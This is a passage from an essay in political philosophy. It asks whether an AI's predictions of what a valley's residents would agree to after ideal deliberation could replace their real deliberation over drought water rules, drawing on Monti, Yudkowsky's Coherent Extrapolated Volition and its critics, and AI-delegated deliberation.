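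In the 2026 paper, Monti calls chatbots "linguistic machines", which perform well in conversation without being communicative agents. The argument goes back to the three claims the townswoman made across the fence. Her claim that the river is low depends on her access to the world, her claim that the farmer should close his gate depends on her standing with him as a neighbour, and her sincerity depends on what she really thinks. Monti argues that a chatbot has none of these relations to support what it says. It also can't question its developers' rules. If they ban a word, it can't use the word, or contest or revise the ban.

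The point about access to the world looks weak now, because an AI connected to the river gauge can check the level as well as the townswoman can. Monti mostly assumes that chatbots have no inner states. His point about standing is much stronger. The AI doesn't grow crops or drink water, so it gives up nothing when it says "we should all give up some water", and it won't have to face anyone at the market after the rule takes effect.

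This is a serious objection to including an AI as a participant. Currie (2026) adds a difficulty for Kitcher in particular, arguing in *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT* that we can't empathise with an agent that lacks knowledge or beliefs, values and interests. If chatbots are such agents, a fisher can't take a chatbot's perspective, and mutual engagement with it is impossible.

Whether the simulation is a communicative agent matters much less if it is used as a predictor. A model can predict a flood without containing water, and the schoolteacher's notebooks were not communicative agents either. Someone who wants to know what the fishers would accept needs a correct answer, and the thought experiment stipulates that the simulation gives one.

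However, once people read a predictor's predictions, it starts to influence them as a participant would. Monti emphasises that people work out what they need in the language available to them, and that chatbots can influence this while developers and skilled users control which values the chatbots express. Suppose the AI's summaries always describe fishing as "income from the river". After a few years, some fishers may describe it that way too, and find cash compensation more acceptable than their parents would have. The AI's later predictions would then be accurate partly because its earlier ones had changed the fishers' views.

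In *Talk to a Human . . . Speak to a Human*, the political scientist Lowry Pressly considers what people might lose and gain when citizens of a democracy deliberate with sophisticated machines. Pressly notes that theorists have written much about how AI affects representation and policymaking, but relatively little about how it affects civic education and the experience of being a citizen.

Callers often press zero to reach a person because the machine can't solve their problem. A perfect system would remove that reason, but a fisher about to lose her livelihood may have another. She may want to talk to somebody who could be ashamed of the decision, or who could go back to the council and fight it. She might press zero even if she knew the clerk would give her the same answer as the machine. Her preference doesn't make the answer wrong, but a council that cared about how it treats her would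 have a person take her call.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed something like the valley's AI. He was asking what people should build a machine to do if it will be vastly more capable than they are. In his first example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew better.

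The AI would work out what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together". This last condition brings the proposal close to an ideal conversation, because it requires the AI to model how people would affect one another. Yudkowsky doesn't want the AI to predict what each person would become alone.

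The AI would then act where people's wishes agree. A strong, clear preference among 10 percent of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one among 60 percent. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Where it couldn't predict what people would come to want, it would leave their options open.

The fishers would welcome the extra weight for objections, but they are only 3 percent of the valley, and their objections might still not be enough to defeat a rule. Under (U), by contrast, one well-founded objection is enough. Leaving options open also helps less with a river than with most things, because the water will go somewhere this August whatever the AI does.

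Yudkowsky is furthest from Habermas on the role of reasons. He guesses that an AI that argued with people, or even showed them its reasoning, would harm them, because they ought to work out their own philosophies. He writes that the result would have "no moral authority" and that he would not be obliged to change his mind if he disagreed with it. Arbital's later restatement, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, links the proposal to a theory that gives such predictions more importance. On that theory, what is right for a given speaker is what that speaker would want after this kind of extrapolation.

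Critics have asked whether people's wishes would survive so much improvement. The forum post *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to solve a puzzle about a mathematical game. If the hunter would turn into someone like the scientist, it is unclear why the scientist's wishes should guide what anyone does for the hunter. Yudkowsky partly anticipated this objection, as he thought that the harder it would be to explain a predicted wish to a person's present self, the less it should count as a reason to act.

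Another post, *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, warns that an all-powerful AI acting for a majority would remove a deterrent that protects minorities. In ordinary politics, nobody can suddenly start oppressing 49 percent of the population without losses or risk, so a majority that has only a slight wish to do so won't start a civil war over it. Yudkowsky had admitted that his design didn't rule out a majority disenfranchising a minority, but he thought that programmers who wrote in protections beforehand would in effect be taking over the world.

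Thomas Cederborg found a problem in a scheme for combining people's wishes that is described on Arbital. In this scheme, people's representatives bargain, and if the talks fail, one person picked at random decides everything. Suppose 1 percent of people sincerely want everyone else to suffer, and the suffering would be 100 times as bad as a good future would be good. If the talks fail, the others face a 99 percent chance of a future worth 1 and a 1 percent chance of a future worth −100. The average is −0.01, which is worse than getting nothing, so they would do better to give the 1 percent all the world's resources in return for not being harmed.

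In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason to reject the scheme. He wrote that anyone who can't reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to carry out the proposal. In the valley, too, an AI could predict everybody's wishes perfectly and still produce a horrible result because somebody chose a bad way to combine them.

Yudkowsky also considers that an AI might be able to predict people accurately only by simulating them in such detail that the simulations became persons. He suggests that if the simulations could not be conscious, the AI might predict individuals less well, though it might still predict broad agreement across a population. This would be a problem in the valley, where the prediction has to cover each fisher. If the AI had to create 650 conscious residents and ruin the livelihoods of some of them,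 they would be affected parties too, and the real conversation would have taken place among them instead of among the valley's actual residents.

### A proposal that people can reject

Yudkowsky considered having a single "Last Judge" review the predicted outcome and approve or veto it. The valley could treat the prediction as a draft and give that power to everyone the rule affects. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, describe a related arrangement, AI-delegated deliberation, in which AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* explains that AI mediation can work only with people who show up, while people represented in a simulation usually can't correct their digital twins. To address both problems, each person would get an agent that learns his or her views, deliberates with the other agents, and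 then returns to that person for revision.

In the valley, the council could publish the predicted rule and the reasons for it, and privately show each resident what the AI expected them to say. Anyone could correct the prediction, raise a new objection or reject the rule, and silence would not count as acceptance. Objections would go to a real meeting, where the growers themselves would have to answer the fishers.

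| What participation can provide | If the council enforces the prediction | If the council offers it as a draft |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Complete | Complete, and open to correction |
| Changed views | Only predicted | Real, among people who study and discuss the draft |
| Consent | None | Real, from people who say yes |
| An answer from one's neighbours | None | Available to anyone who objects |

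Some people would reject the draft even if the AI were perfectly accurate. The fisher's refusal doesn't contradict the AI's prediction that she would accept the rule after a month's conversation, because she has only spent twenty minutes reading a leaflet. The council should give her the conversation. If the AI is right, she will accept the rule, and the valley will have been delayed by a month. If she still refuses after a good conversation, the residents will have learned something important about the AI or the rule.

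The bigger danger is that the right to reject becomes a formality. After the AI has been right fifty times, a neighbour may tell the fisher that she is only arguing with a wiser version of herself. Yudkowsky comes close to this view when he calls it silly, and even harmful, to argue with one's own extrapolated volition. But the fisher has to consider the matter herself to tell whether the AI has described her considered view, and the neighbour wants her to skip that step. The council could reduce the pressure by asking residents to write down their own views before they see the prediction, and by forbidding anyone to cite the AI's track record against an objection.

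*Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) is more cautious about this arrangement. It recommends keeping language models well away from formal decisions and using them to strengthen informal public discussion. Putting an AI's draft on the council's agenda comes close to involving it in a formal decision, since whoever writes a draft has a large influence on what people argue about. The council could reduce that influence by letting residents put forward rival drafts on equal terms.

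Contesting a draft also takes time. If the river will fall below the mark in ten days, the valley's residents can't spend a month on objections. They could put the predicted rule into force at once, set a date on which it lapses, and hear objections in the meantime. This works only if people can undo or repair any harm the rule causes. A grower whose orchard dies in the third week gains little when the rule lapses in the sixth. The residents would do better to deliberate about drought rules in a wet year and leave only the unforeseen details to the AI.

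Babies, people with advanced dementia and people not yet born can't reject a draft. The AI takes nothing away from them, because its prediction doesn't replace an answer they could have given, and it may serve them better than a grower with an orchard to protect. But nobody can ask them whether the prediction is right. For future people, there may be no definite answer to predict, because the decision about the river will affect who lives there. The council could appoint someone to argue against the AI's account of their interests, and choose rules that the people living there in fifty years will still be able to reverse.
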